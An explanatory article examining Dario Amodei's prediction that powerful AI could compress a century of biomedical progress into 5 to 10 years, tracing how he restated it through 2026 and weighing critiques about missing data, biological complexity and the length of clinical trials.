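# Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could end most infectious disease and cancer

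## What Amodei predicted and how he has restated it

Dario Amodei is chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In October 2024 he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on what the world might look like if advanced AI goes well. The first two of its five parts are about medicine. Amodei guesses that with AI, biology could make in 5 to 10 years the progress that would otherwise take 50 to 100, an idea he calls the "compressed 21st century". He says the results might include the prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious disease, the elimination of most cancer, and cures for most genetic disease and mental illness. He has since repeated the forecast in several forms, most visibly in a November 2026 video for prospective buyers of Anthropic's shares.

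Before working on AI, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton and did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, according to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*. He then served as vice president of research at OpenAI and left in 2021 with his sister Daniela to start Anthropic. By his own account, he collected large-scale measurements of proteins while working on mass spectrometry, and in neuroscience he built probes for small groups of neurons. He writes that he is not an expert on psychiatric disease. At the ceremony for Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November 2026, he spoke about his father, Riccardo, who died of a disease whose cure rate rose to about 95% some three or four years later, as Singh reported in *At Anthropic’s $81 Billion Nasdaq Debut, Dario Amodei Spoke About His Father* (2026).

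### When the clock starts

The 5 to 10 years are counted from the arrival of what Amodei calls powerful AI, not from the essay's publication. He prefers this term to "artificial general intelligence", which he finds imprecise and full of hype.

Amodei defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming and mathematics. It can, for example, prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and write difficult software from scratch. It can do anything a person can do from a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments, and do it better than the most capable humans. It can work on its own on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification where a good employee would. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. The hardware that trained it can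 run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can take separate jobs or work together. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could come "as early as 2026", allowed that it might take much longer, and set the question of timing aside. His medical forecast therefore depends on when powerful AI arrives. If it arrives in 2040, cancer could still be common in 2045 without contradicting the forecast, though perhaps his hunch about 2026 would have been wrong. He also says at the outset that he is describing a world in which everything goes right with AI, and he spends most of his public time on the ways it might not.

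### The medical claims

Amodei expects reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a claim that doesn't cover deliberately engineered germs. He argues that much of the progress was made in the twentieth century, and that mRNA vaccines, which give the body's cells genetic instructions for making a piece of a germ, already point toward a vaccine for anything. He says "nearly" because drug-resistant strains that evolve inside hospitals could keep medicine from reaching 100%, as he explains in a footnote. Even with a vaccine, he thinks eradicating a disease depends on poverty and inequality. He guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years.

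Amodei writes that reductions of 95% or more in both cancer incidence and mortality "seem possible", though he would not be surprised if some rare, difficult cancers persisted. Incidence is the rate at which people develop a disease and mortality is the rate at which they die of it, and the two can move separately. A drug that cured every leukemia patient would bring leukemia mortality to zero without changing incidence. A new screening program can raise recorded incidence, because doctors find tumors they would have missed, while mortality falls. To cut both by 95%, medicine would have to stop most cancers from forming, and Amodei is especially keen on drugs that would catch cancer in its infancy.

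In support, he argues that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year, so human science is already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. A 2% yearly decline compounds to a cut of about 64% over 50 years and 87% over 100, and would take nearly 150 years to reach 95%. So the 95% figure assumes more than a sped-up version of the present trend.

Amodei writes that better embryo screening would prevent most genetic disease in future children, and that a safer descendant of CRISPR, the gene-editing technique, "may cure" most of it in people alive now. He expects disorders that affect a large share of the body's cells to persist longest.

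Amodei sees a good chance that fairly simple interventions will eventually prevent Alzheimer's disease once researchers understand its cause, but he warns that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. He groups heart disease, diabetes, obesity and autoimmune disease together under improved treatment. This is the mildest wording on his list, though it may understate what he expects, since he adds that most of these conditions seem easier to address than cancer or Alzheimer's.

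Amodei writes in the neuroscience section that most mental illness "can probably be cured", including post-traumatic stress disorder, depression, schizophrenia and addiction, though he calls this a guess. He is less sure about conditions that may be part of the brain's structure from early life, such as psychopathy and some intellectual disabilities. He thinks embryo screening might prevent much psychiatric illness, but many genes contribute to it, and parents who select against those genes could unknowingly select against good traits.

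The whole list rests on Amodei's estimate that powerful AI would raise the rate of major biological discoveries at least tenfold. The entries are his sense of what a century of such discoveries would make possible. He writes that they are "not based on any rigorous methodology" and will almost certainly prove wrong in the details, and he says that everything in the essay "could very easily be wrong". He would like a group of specialists to write a better essay.

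### How anyone would check

Researchers can confirm that medicine has cured or eliminated a disease only by counting patients, and those counts come late. A new drug or vaccine normally goes through three phases of clinical trials. In phase 1, researchers give it to a small number of people to learn whether it is safe and at what dose. In phase 2, they look for first signs of benefit in a larger group. In phase 3, they compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in large groups, often thousands of people, to confirm that it works.

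Before a trial begins, researchers choose an endpoint, the outcome they will use to judge whether the treatment works, such as death, relapse or infection. Some endpoints take years to observe. To find out whether a pill prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to give it to people who are still well and wait to see who develops dementia. They can save time by using a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement, such as a blood marker or tumor size, that stands in for the outcome patients care about. But a treatment can improve the surrogate without helping the patient, as when a drug shrinks tumors but doesn't lengthen anyone's life.

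Researchers could find a way to prevent most cancers seven years after powerful AI arrives, and cancer mortality might still not have fallen by 95% at the forecast's ten-year deadline. Amodei acknowledges a similar possibility in a footnote to the boldest item on his list, a doubling of the human lifespan, which people might achieve within the period without yet knowing it. His cancer prediction is about the death rate itself, which is a stricter test than the discovery of a treatment.

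### The restatements

Amodei described the compressed century in an interview with the CBS program *60 Minutes*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic CEO阿莫代伊预言：癌症、心脏病等重大疾病或在10年内成为历史* (2026), he thought that AI working with leading scientists might speed up medical progress tenfold, help find cures for most cancers and prevent Alzheimer's, which is close to what he wrote in the essay.

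In a post on X on 15 August 2026, Amodei said that of all the complaints people make about Anthropic and its competitors, the fairest was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises". He wrote that saying AI will cure cancer had become "more a cliché than it is inspiring", that most people thought it deceptive, and that what would work "is actually curing cancer". He did not withdraw the forecast, and in the same post he cited the 2024 essay as evidence that his public message had not been disproportionately negative. Constantin pointed out in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (2026) that Anthropic was then weeks from an expected share sale.

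Amodei soon repeated the forecast in a post, giving AI five to ten years to help cure most human diseases, as The News International reported on 28 August in *Anthropic’s CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could cure most diseases* (2026). On 23 September he shared the news that Claude had helped discover a molecular machine, possibly a new mechanism for editing genes, which Mion covered in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026). Amodei wrote that curing most diseases in five to ten years sounds hard to achieve but could still happen if researchers can apply AI at every stage of biomedical work, according to the Chinese outlet 界面新闻 in *Anthropic CEO：AI有望在未来10年内“治愈大多数疾病”* (2026). In 2024 he had counted the years from the arrival of AI with a certain level of ability, but in September 2026 he counted them from the present and made the forecast depend on how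 widely drug developers use AI.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, with the US securities regulator on 26 October. It includes a letter from the company's seven co-founders. In the medical passage, which Turner quotes in *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (2026), the founders say they believe AI will profoundly accelerate biology, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They also write that AI could, "if managed well", bring cures for major diseases within reach, but neither statement includes a date.

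The boldest version came two weeks later, in a roadshow video for prospective shareholders that Anthropic released on 10 November. The video lasts about 42 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). In it, Amodei names cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness, and predicts that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". The "I think" hedges this somewhat. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) also quotes him as adding at least one condition, that "if we do this right", people can create "an age of miracles".

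Amodei's predicted dates have hardly changed since 2024. In his essay that year, he imagined that the world might achieve the whole list "7-12 years from now" on an aggressive timeline, with about two years until powerful AI and then the 5 to 10 years after it. Counted from October 2024, that is 2031 to 2036. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 also ends in 2036. But the essay presented those years as the fast case and allowed for slower ones. The much-quoted sentence from the video mentions neither a slower case nor powerful AI.

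Amodei's goals for particular diseases have also grown. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) compared the two versions. The goal for heart disease was better treatment, and now it is to make the disease a thing of the past. The change for Alzheimer's is larger than it looks, because prevention without reversal would leave the disease in people who already have it, many of whom would still be alive at the end of the decade. The goals for cancer and mental illness are nearly the same as before, except that they now include the stubborn cases Amodei had expected to remain. The four diseases he names in the video do not include infectious or genetic disease, but the founders' letter includes both.

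The image of the relic does have a forerunner in the essay, where Amodei expressed the hope that his friends' children would grow up to hear of disease the way people now hear of scurvy or smallpox. He also explained there why he usually said little about AI's benefits. He wrote that AI companies that dwell on them can sound like propagandists, and that it is bad for the soul to spend too much time "talking your book", which is investors' slang for promoting what one already owns. The November forecast was part of the pitch for a share sale worth about $81 billion, by Singh's figures. That does not make it false, but it is the version of the prediction with the most money at stake, and it has the fewest qualifications.

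### From forecast to promise

Other people then shortened the wording of the forecast further. Reece's transcript of the clip circulating on 10 November, in *Disease relics* (2026), lacks the words "if we do this right" and goes straight from "less than a decade" to a remark about which company society will trust. TechSpot's headline had Amodei "promise" that AI "will eliminate" cancer and Alzheimer's, and Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* also uses "promise". In Korea, the headline of 박's *앤트로픽 CEO "암·알츠하이머 10년내 과거 유물 될 것"* (2026) drops "I think" and says flatly that the two diseases will be relics within ten years. Neither "promise" nor "cure" occurs in the lines that circulated. Doctors who replied that nobody can cure cancer in ten years were answering a slightly stronger claim than Amodei's, though his own claim also gave them plenty to object to.

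Some writers kept the caution. Ramesh used "could help cure" in the title *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (2026). On 3 December, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) featured a more cautious line from the 2024 essay, that intelligence may be very powerful but "isn't magic fairy dust". Amodei was arguing there against people who expect a superhuman AI to transform the world in days.

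### Whether powerful AI has arrived

As of December 2026, AI meets parts of Amodei's definition of powerful AI. AI systems have proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove, which is the first example he gives of what powerful AI can do. They write difficult software from scratch, operate computers on their own, and often finish jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Amodei considered the standard for speed roughly met in 2024, since that year's models could already read and write 10 to 100 times faster than people.

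It is harder to judge whether AI meets Amodei's definition in biology. In a prospectus passage that Turner quotes, Anthropic says it has begun to make biological discoveries directly with Claude. It gives the molecular machine as an example, but says only that the machine "might have the potential" to become a biotechnology tool. One such discovery falls short of outperforming Nobel laureates across the field. The definition also requires AI to beat the most capable humans at everything they can do from a computer, and to work for weeks without help. Amodei set no test for either requirement, so informed people could examine the same models and disagree about whether powerful AI exists.

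In January 2026, Amodei still placed powerful AI in the future, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity "is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". His forecasts from August onward count years from when he made them. This fits a period that began in 2026 or is about to begin, but none of the remarks quoted above gives a starting date. If powerful AI did arrive in 2026, the original essay's five-to-ten-year window runs from 2031 to 2036. If Amodei would date its arrival later, the window moves later too, and the decade he gave investors no longer follows from the essay.

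## The case that AI could speed up biology tenfold

Whenever the forecast period begins, the forecast depends on biology then moving about ten times as fast as it does now. Amodei bases his case on an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and once it runs out of planes, extra pilots don't help much. He treats intelligence as the same kind of input and asks what its returns are for a given task, meaning how much faster the task would go with more or better thinking if nothing else changed.

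### What thinking alone can't speed up

Amodei names five things that can limit progress on a task, however intelligent the people or machines working on it are. Physical processes take time, so an experiment on cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are many theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that even an enormous increase in computing power lets people predict them only slightly further ahead. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, and a well-behaved AI would have to respect them. The fifth limit is the laws of physics, which no amount of intelligence can break.

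In biology, Amodei worries most about slow experiments, poor data and the complexity of living things, and he thinks human rules become important once trials begin. Animal experiments can take months, and studies of people can take years or decades. Biologists have plenty of data, but much of it is noisy or indirect. For example, the protein measurements Amodei once collected left out a lot, including which type of cell a protein came from and where in the cell it was.

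These limits are why he rejects an overnight transformation. In a 2026 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic’s CEO*, he doubted that a godlike machine would do much better at such problems than 100 million AIs at the level of the best humans, because at some point researchers just have to try things. But he also rejects the view that the limits prevent greater intelligence from helping much. He expects AI to work around many of them eventually, for example by finding ways to learn from cells in a dish what now requires live animals. The framework doesn't specify how quickly that would happen, so someone could accept all of it and still expect biology to go only twice as fast.

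### A virtual biologist

Amodei has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses and designs experiments, runs them through laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. Many biologists have long doubted that AI can do much for their field, arguing that it may analyze data better but can't produce more data or improve what they have. Amodei thinks this objection applies only to AI used as a tool for data analysis.

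In *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from late 2024, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Amodei what a biologist's day would look like with such AI. Amodei said the AIs would begin as something like graduate students. A professor would give one a project, and it would read the literature, order equipment, check images for contamination, run the statistics and decide on the next experiment. A Nobel-winning biologist who once had 50 students might have 1,000 AI ones. Later, the AIs would direct the humans.

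This step follows almost directly from the definition of powerful AI, so anyone who accepts that such AI will exist has little reason to reject it. It answers the objection about data, since a virtual biologist can collect better data, but the cells in its experiments would grow no faster than those in anyone else's.

### Where the tenfold figure comes from

Amodei argues that a tiny number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. Most are techniques for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, mRNA vaccines, genome sequencing and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack cancer and return them. He told Fridman that biology's biggest problem is that "you can't see what's going on", and that researchers are even less able to change it. A new microscope or gene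 editor eases these problems in thousands of laboratories at once.

A few tools plausibly matter far more than the rest, but the numbers are Amodei's own estimates. He does not count the discoveries or give a method for dividing the credit.

He then argues that these discoveries have high returns to intelligence. A small group of researchers makes most of them, often the same people repeatedly, which he takes as a sign of skill. Many could have come years earlier. They also tend to come from scrappy projects that few thought promising, so he concludes that ingenuity matters more than money.

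These observations about the history of science are evidence, but each has another explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets a bigger laboratory and better students, which help with the next one. People remember the low-budget projects that succeeded and forget the ones that failed. Amodei also mentions the years when the scientific community gave mRNA research little support. More geniuses might not have helped there unless some of them had been deciding which research to fund.

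CRISPR is Amodei's main example of a late discovery. He writes that biologists had known about this part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. In the interview that Sozai transcribes, he said that someone heard a lecture on bacterial immunity and connected it to gene therapy, and that this connection was possible 30 years ago.

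The history of CRISPR supports Amodei less than the 25-year gap suggests. Biologists noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but they didn't show by experiment that it helps protect bacteria from viruses until 2007. They turned it into a gene-editing tool in 2012. So most of the 25 years went into learning what the DNA was for, and cleverness alone might have shortened the wait by only about five years. Still, researchers first suspected the immune role when they compared DNA sequences on computers, and an AI that had read all the published research might have suspected it sooner.

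Amodei also points to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein, as a proof of principle. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, described its development in a Stanford conversation that McDowell (2026) published. Structural biologists had spent some 50 years working out about 150,000 structures, out of roughly 200 million known proteins. Most people thought the field was 10 or 20 years away from having enough data and good enough algorithms, but DeepMind succeeded with the data that existed. This is good evidence that intelligence can make up for some missing data, though AlphaFold still needed half a century of slow laboratory work to learn from.

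Many of these discoveries, "perhaps most", don't depend on one another, so AIs could pursue them in parallel. Amodei suspects that hundreds remain to be made. If powerful AI raised the rate from one a year to ten, 5 to 10 years would bring the 50 to 100 discoveries that would otherwise take biologists 50 to 100 years, which is what he means by the compressed century.

Amodei is very skeptical of getting 100 years of progress in a single year, though he is open to getting 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. These views are consistent because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. Suppose a discovery takes five rounds of animal experiments, each lasting six months and depending on the results of the last. Those five rounds will take two and a half years no matter how many AIs work on them. With enough laboratories, though, a thousand such projects could run at the same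 time. More intelligence can multiply the number of projects, and perhaps save a round or two through better choices, but some of the delay remains.

No measurement in this argument supports the factor of ten, which Amodei calls a guess based partly on his general experience as a biologist. He admitted to Fridman that he "wasn't an expert" once he got to the biology sections. AI learns most reliably on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and in early 2026 Amodei told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that his one bit of fundamental uncertainty was about tasks that are hard to verify, such as "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR". The doubt was small, since he put himself at 90% on a ten-year timeline, but his medical forecast depends on that kind of discovery.

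### Why he thinks trials would go faster

New treatments still have to pass clinical trials, and Amodei agrees they are too slow. He blames some of the delay on bureaucracy but argues that much of it comes from the drugs themselves. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects, so researchers need huge trials to find out whether it is worth taking.

Trials of more effective drugs need fewer patients, which supports Amodei's case. The number needed falls roughly with the square of the effect, so researchers can detect an effect three times as large with about a ninth as many people. Regulators also move faster when a treatment plainly works. By Amodei's count, they approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks two would have been enough. If a drug takes about a year from start to finish and researchers need only a few tries, the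 whole process fits within 5 to 10 years.

Amodei also hopes that AI will improve clinical trials. He suggested to Fridman that better statistical design might let researchers enroll 500 people in two months where they once needed 5,000 people, $100 million and a year. Researchers might also be able to move some experiments from patients to animals, and some from animals to simulations.

The COVID vaccines are evidence that a highly effective product can get through clinical trials quickly, although they are one case, from a pandemic. Amodei's argument about trials also depends on the assumption that AI would mostly find products that effective.

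### Mental illness and poor countries

Amodei applies the same tenfold speedup to neuroscience and sees four routes to treating mental illness. Chemists and geneticists could find new drugs and the genes behind psychiatric disorders. Better instruments could record and alter the activity of individual neurons, as optogenetics already does by making neurons fire in response to light. Ideas from AI could help explain how networks of neurons go wrong in psychosis or mood disorders. AI could also improve behavioral treatment, including by acting as a personal coach that helps people stick to their treatment.

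In this part of the essay, Amodei introduces the argument that AI research itself will help neuroscience. Artificial neural networks are much easier to experiment on than brains, and he notes that researchers studying how these networks work internally found a computational mechanism that others later found in mice. This is a single example, and he says he hasn't followed neuroscience closely in recent years.

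Amodei guesses that the four routes would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI, and then divides by ten. But we can use a tenfold speedup to predict when cures would come only if we know how long they would take otherwise. Nobody knows that for schizophrenia, so this forecast depends on guesses about both the speedup and the time needed without AI, while his forecast about discoveries depends only on a guess about the speedup.

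Amodei is less confident about poor countries, where corruption and weak institutions are bigger obstacles and intelligence may help less. He still takes hope from past campaigns, which eradicated smallpox and nearly eradicated polio and guinea worm. Some new technologies would also be easier to deliver. With a one-dose malaria vaccine, health workers would not have to treat every new infection. A gene drive, a genetic change that spreads itself through a wild population, could eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria without health workers having to reach each patient.

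He bases his guess that half the benefits would reach the poorest countries on examples like these. The guess covers the same 5 to 10 years in which researchers are supposed to make the discoveries, so a cure that arrived in year eight would have to spread almost immediately. He writes that medicine has an unusually good record of reaching people once it exists, but he told Fridman that it has been hard to get people to adopt even technologies with very strong evidence behind them.

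### Who else expects this

Hassabis has made a similar forecast. He told *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI could end all disease, possibly within ten years, according to Business Today's *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025). VentureBeat quotes a more cautious version, in which he says "one day maybe".

Demis Hassabis's reasons differ somewhat from Amodei's. At Stanford he put his hopes in a series of specialized systems like AlphaFold, which finds a protein structure in seconds when that used to take years. His drug company, Isomorphic Labs, is trying to combine several advances of that size to cut drug discovery from years to months, or perhaps weeks. According to McDowell's transcript, he also said there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now and that AI companies should stop talking about curing cancer "and actually cure cancer". Because of AlphaFold, he has a stronger record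 than anyone else in this debate, but it sped up only one step of research, and the timeline he hopes for doesn't include drug trials.

Jonah Cool, a cell biologist and geneticist, leads Anthropic's life sciences partnerships. He told Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, that science is repetitive and often tedious, and that AI agents can take over much of the analysis and coordination between experiments. Grace Huynh, who directs AI applications at the nonprofit Allen Institute, agreed that agents could speed up analysis that now takes months, but she wants to use them for specific parts of research rather than everywhere. Huynh doesn't work for an AI company, though her institute is a partner of Anthropic's.

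The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault also supports the argument in *Building AI Neuroscience* (2026), written with the Amaranth Foundation. He says a junior neuroscientist may work on one project for a decade, and argues that AI agents able to read papers, analyze data and design experiments could "vastly accelerate" the field. He cites Amodei's essay, so his view is more an agreement with the argument than separate evidence for it.

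### From discoveries to cures

Even if AI found new tools ten times as fast, the remaining work would also have to speed up for cures to arrive ten times as fast. If major discoveries account for half of progress, the bottom of Amodei's range, and everything else continues at today's speed, overall progress would be 5.5 times as fast. Ten years would bring 55 years' worth. Amodei says everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows" from the major discoveries, but he gives no separate evidence for this.

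The delay between a discovery and its use in patients also matters. Regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment in late 2023, about 11 years after researchers showed how to use CRISPR for gene editing. If AI found ten such tools in its first year and each took 11 years to reach patients, the world would eventually get ten times as many treatments, but none would arrive within the period Amodei's forecast covers. They could arrive in time if each drug took about a year, as he estimates, so his forecast depends heavily on his claims about trials.

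Laboratories would also have to keep up. Cool told Goldman that a scientist may want to run 100 experiments but have money for only 10. AI can help pick the best 10, which could be very valuable, but a laboratory in that position already has more ideas than it can test.

In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei published by Asimov Press, Niko McCarty argues that tools like CRISPR come from a deeper understanding of cells, and that biologists need faster experiments and better data to get it. Biologists still can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein inside *E. coli*, the most studied bacterium, without trying it. If McCarty is right, slow experiments would hold back the discovery of tools as well as their use, putting the tenfold rate in doubt.

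McCarty does think researchers can ease some of these limits. Copying a gene and putting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because laboratories have to wait for *E. coli* to grow, and it doubles about every 20 minutes. A bacterium from a salt marsh in Georgia doubles in 9.4 minutes, and he estimates that cells growing twice as fast could save a day or two per experiment.

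## The case that experiments and trials will set the pace

Many of the scientists who reject Amodei's timeline still expect AI to be very useful. But they doubt that medicine is limited mainly by a shortage of intelligence. They point to missing data, the complexity of disease and the time it takes to test a treatment in people. Amodei has a reply to each point, and some arithmetic shows that his reply about trials is partly right.

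### Missing data

Besides slow experiments, McCarty worries about limited measurements and high costs. Nobody knows what hundreds of the genes in *E. coli* do. Most methods for studying a cell's molecules give a single snapshot, so researchers rarely see how a cell changes over time. Reading DNA has become very cheap, but laboratories still pay about 10 cents per letter to write it, a price that has stayed flat or risen since 2020. At that price, the DNA for a protein of 1,000 amino acids costs about $300, and the DNA for a million such proteins designed by an AI would cost $300 million.

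McCarty therefore wants better laboratory tools first. He compares the situation to the chicken and the egg because AI would help biologists build those tools, but a model that can simulate a cell needs measurements nobody has made yet.

AlphaFold didn't have this problem, as Transformer, a publication about AI, explained in an August 2026 article on curing cancer. DeepMind could train it on the Protein Data Bank, where structural biologists have deposited their results since 1971. Each entry gives a protein's measured shape in a standard format. AlphaFold's task was always to predict a three-dimensional shape, and biologists already had ways to check whether a prediction was right.

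Cancer researchers have nothing like it. Their large collections of tumor DNA, such as The Cancer Genome Atlas, which covers 33 types of cancer, don't pair each tumor with the treatment that would cure it, and that treatment could be a pill, a vaccine or a batch of living cells. A biopsy shows only some of a tumor's cells at one moment. Measuring a cell's contents usually kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug. Much of the older data is in paper notebooks or on obsolete disks, often without details that another scientist would need. Whether a treatment lengthens someone's life is the most important thing to measure, and it takes the longest.

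Amodei agrees with much of this, and McCarty approvingly quotes his complaint about noisy data. Amodei's virtual biologist, which would collect the missing data itself, answers part of the objection well. Like a human biologist, an AI wouldn't need a complete database before choosing a useful experiment. McCarty's objection applies most to AI that would predict results without doing experiments.

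An AI scientist would still need people or robots to do the physical lab work, though. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organization FutureHouse, on a project that kept failing in his laboratory. After six months, his team found that a chemical was leaking out of a rubber gasket. To find the leak, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily residue. Jacob Kimmel, co-founder of the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that industrial robots still struggle with biology research. By the article's estimate, they are years, if not decades, away from being able to handle a wriggling mouse pup.

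Amodei expects much less delay. He told Patel that once powerful AI exists, revolutionizing robotics might "tack on another year or two". Until then, people could carry out the AI's instructions, but the number of trained people is limited, and they work at human speed.

### From molecules to a whole body

Even with very good data about molecules, researchers could not predict what will happen to a patient. Some diseases, such as sickle cell anemia, come from a fault in a single molecule, but cancer is more than 200 diseases, and each can involve several organs. Before any of its cells spread, a breast tumor releases proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for the cancer. Transformer argues that AlphaFold could predict the shapes of all these proteins, but the shapes would not show why the proteins help the cancer spread.

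In McCarty's example, scientists deleted a mouse gene called Akt1, which makes an important signaling protein. About 40% of the mice died as newborns. The other 60% survived and seemed entirely normal, because related proteins can partly fill in for the missing one. Scientists could not have predicted which mice would live from knowing what the gene does.

Dave Ricks, chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly, made a similar point on a podcast that Angelo covered in *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (2026). Speaking figuratively, he said that predicting a protein's structure is "one maybe 1,000th" of the problems in drug discovery. He also said that general-purpose language models were "not particularly good" at biology and chemistry questions, though he said this in early 2026 and it may already be out of date. He expects more from narrow models trained on scientific data, a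 view fairly close to Hassabis's.

Amodei replies that the best tools let biologists work around complexity without understanding all of it. With CRISPR, for example, a researcher can switch off one gene in a living cell and see what changes. The number of cancers is also less of a problem if millions of AIs can work on them at once, and some treatments work against many kinds. Immunotherapy drugs such as pembrolizumab help some patients in each of more than a dozen kinds of cancer. But doctors usually need separate evidence for each cancer, from patients who have it, and rare cancers have few patients.

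The journalist Kelsey Piper expects AI to transform the world but is skeptical of the prediction about cancer, as Demsas explains in *Do we need to build God to cure cancer?* (2026). Piper argues that cancer research is full of the hard-to-verify tasks that Amodei himself is less sure about. Testing a new cancer drug requires a trial, whereas a computer can test new software in seconds.

### Why a better drug may not mean a faster trial

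*AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), by Ruxandra Teslo, is the most detailed criticism of Amodei's view of trials. Teslo, who has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded the Clinical Trial Abundance project, was responding to the Patel interview. She attributes to Amodei the suggestion that trials might take one year. In the published transcript, Patel says "suppose it takes a year", just after Amodei says that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". The misattribution makes little difference, since Amodei had given a similar figure in his 2024 essay.

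Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail, and AI may well lower that rate. But hospitals don't recruit patients faster because a drug is good, and its benefits and side effects still take time to appear. She adds that AI can't predict a drug's results with near certainty without much more data from people, which researchers get by running trials.

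Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones, mostly in older women. Researchers can test drugs for it in rats that have had their ovaries removed, because these rats lose bone much as women do after menopause. Results in the rats predict results in people so well that 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, against about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion.

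This is strong evidence that more reliable drugs don't make trials shorter. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, which depends on how much a drug helps, because a drug can be very likely to work and still help only a little.

### The arithmetic of a trial

We can calculate how much a stronger drug would help. Many trials compare how often a bad outcome, such as death or relapse, happens in two groups. The hazard ratio is the rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the comparison group, so 0.5 means the drug halves the rate. The statistics depend mostly on how many of these outcomes, or events, the researchers see.

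Suppose the two groups are the same size. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and they accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when the drug does nothing. A standard formula gives the number of events they need:

events = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln hazard ratio)² ≈ 31.4 / (ln hazard ratio)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The researchers need about 630 events for a drug that cuts the rate by a fifth, but about 65 for one that halves it. So Amodei is right that powerful drugs need much smaller trials.

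How long researchers wait for those events depends on the disease. The table compares two diseases. One is an advanced cancer that causes 50 deaths a year for every 100 untreated patients under observation, and the other develops in 0.5% of untreated people each year. A person-year is one person followed for one year.

| Hazard ratio | Events needed | Person-years, advanced cancer | Person-years, preventing the rarer disease |
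|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 630 | 1,400 | 140,000 |
| 0.65 | 170 | 410 | 41,000 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 170 | 17,400 |

For the advanced cancer, a trial of a few hundred patients could show within about a year that a drug halves the death rate. To show that a drug prevents half the cases of the rarer disease, researchers would have to follow 17,400 people for a year, or 5,800 for three years. Recruiting them would take additional time.

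Some endpoints include a fixed wait. If researchers want to know whether patients stay in remission for five years, they have to wait five years, even if the drug cures everyone. They might see much sooner that fewer treated patients were relapsing, and Teslo notes that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming. But they would not yet know whether the patients were cured.

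Small trials also provide little evidence about safety. In the advanced cancer trial with 170 patients, about 85 would get the drug. If it caused a fatal reaction in one person in 1,000, the chance of seeing even one case would be about 8%. Doctors may accept that risk for a dying patient, but they are much less likely to accept it for a pill that millions of healthy people would take for years. Preventing most cancer might require that kind of product.

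### Why COVID vaccines were quick to test

Amodei's best example of a fast trial involved a very effective vaccine and a very common disease. Pfizer and BioNTech began their main COVID vaccine trial in late July 2020 and enrolled more than 43,000 people. By mid-November they had counted 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The placebo group fell ill at a rate of about 7% a year, roughly 15 times the rate in the prevention example above.

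At 0.5% a year, the placebo group would have had about 11 cases in the same time. The vaccine was so effective that this might still have been enough to show it worked. A trial of an equally effective cancer-prevention pill would take longer. The vaccine protected people within weeks, and those who caught COVID usually felt ill within days. But most people diagnosed with cancer a few months into a prevention trial would already have had a tumor when they took their first pill.

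Amodei's view that the vaccines should have taken about two months also looks too optimistic. The two Pfizer doses were three weeks apart, and the researchers began counting cases a week after the second. Those four weeks would have left about a month for early safety tests, recruitment, counting cases and the regulators' review.

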